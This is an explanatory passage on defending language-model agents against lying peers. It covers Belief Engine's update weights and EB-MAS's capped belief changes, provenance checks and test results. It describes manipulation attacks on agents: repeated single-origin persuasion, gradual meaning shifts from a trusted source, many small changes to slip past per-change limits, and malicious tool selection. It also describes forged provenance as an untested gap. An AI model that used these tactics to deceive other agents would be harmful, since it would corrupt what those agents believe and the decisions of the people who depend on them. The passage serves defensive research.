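Arguments in favour have a plus sign and arguments against have a minus sign. Anchoring is the weight of the arguments the agent starts with, and uptake is the weight of those it hears later. The language model receives the resulting position as an instruction when it writes its next message and cannot change the position directly.

Each argument in favour multiplies the odds by 1 + strength × weight. With a weight of 0.2, an argument of strength 0.8 multiplies them by only 1.16, so it would take about 20 distinct arguments of that strength to match one honest report with a likelihood ratio of 19. But the strengths aren't likelihood ratios, because the model that assigns them was trained on people's ratings of argument quality, and a well-made argument for a false claim can score highly. The system also has no separate setting for how much the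 agent trusts a speaker.

The rule against near-duplicates limits what a liar can gain by repetition. In a controlled test, repeating equivalent evidence three or five times left the agent's position unchanged. The system can also undo an argument's effect, because it recalculates the position from the arguments that still count. An earlier version kept a running total of arguments' effects and didn't subtract an argument's effect when a stronger duplicate replaced that argument. Such a system would also have trouble removing the effect of a lie.

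The two settings worked as intended. In debates against an opponent of compulsory voting, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini started at about +0.93 on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. In 150 debates on five topics, pairs of agents using Belief Engine ended 0.53 apart on average, compared with 1.12 for agents prompted to reconsider their own positions. But the researchers point out that a smaller gap doesn't show that the agents are closer to the truth.

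The researchers also tested whether the rule could reproduce changes of mind among 2,495 people who had taken part in online discussions. Its typical error was 0.466, only slightly lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. More than half of the participants didn't change their minds, and 400 moved against the evidence they had received. None of these tests measured whether Belief Engine helps an agent reject a lie.

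### EB-MAS

Li and colleagues designed EB-MAS (Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System) to resist manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to the agent's stored beliefs and lists the evidence for it. The system checks signatures, timestamps and the route the evidence took, and treats sources with a common origin as dependent. It then accepts the change, reduces it, rejects it, or holds it for verification. The agent can't act on a held change or pass it on.

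The largest change that the system permits is:

limit = scale × evidence quality × (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − influence risk)

Evidence quality combines how well the evidence supports the claim with how reliable and independent its sources are. Influence risk is higher when a message relies on urgency, authority or unsupported repetition. If the scale is 1, evidence quality is 0.5, uncertainty is 0.4 and influence risk is 0.5, the limit on the change in belief is 0.15. If a message would raise the strength of a belief from 0.5 to 0.95, the system raises it only to 0.65.

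Oddly, this formula allows the smallest changes when the agent is most uncertain, whereas under Bayes' rule a report moves an undecided agent further than one that is already nearly sure. The limit may protect an undecided agent from a lie, but it also slows the agent's learning from an honest peer.

A liar could get around a limit on the size of each belief change by causing many small changes. EB-MAS therefore also compares the total change in a belief with all the evidence accumulated for it. Li and colleagues tested this in four-round interactions with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks included repeated persuasion from a single origin and gradual changes of meaning from a trusted source.

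| Safeguard | Unsafe changes stored, of 240 attacks | Legitimate changes blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| Accept only verified origins | 24 | 0 |
| EB-MAS without checks on shared origins and total change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows that those two checks accounted for all of the benefit in this test. Li and colleagues had matched attacks and legitimate changes on the number of sources, the support from evidence and the declared reliability, so the other safeguards could do little to tell them apart. In an earlier test, in which attackers tried to make an agent choose a malicious tool, a simple list of trusted tools blocked every attack, as did EB-MAS.

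Stricter settings can block more legitimate messages. In a separate test on deceptive requests containing images, Li and colleagues varied how readily EB-MAS blocked a response. With one setting, an unsafe response got through in 6.7% of deceptive cases, and EB-MAS blocked 3.0% of harmless cases. With a stricter setting, an unsafe response got through in 1.8% of deceptive cases, but EB-MAS blocked 18.7% of harmless cases.

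Other parts of the design have less support. Li and colleagues illustrate the design's effect on a player who sacrifices a partner to win trust in the game Werewolf, but only in a simulation where they assumed how beliefs would change. They also propose a rule that gives agreement less weight when its sources seem coordinated, but the four-round test covered only shared origins, not the full rule for groups.

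EB-MAS relies on accurate records of where evidence came from, and Li and colleagues leave tests of forged provenance and corrupted registries to future work. They also treat the truthfulness of sources as a separate question. If a trusted peer with a valid signature lies about a server that only that peer can see, EB-MAS can limit how far the agent's belief moves or hold the report for verification, but somebody still has to inspect the server.
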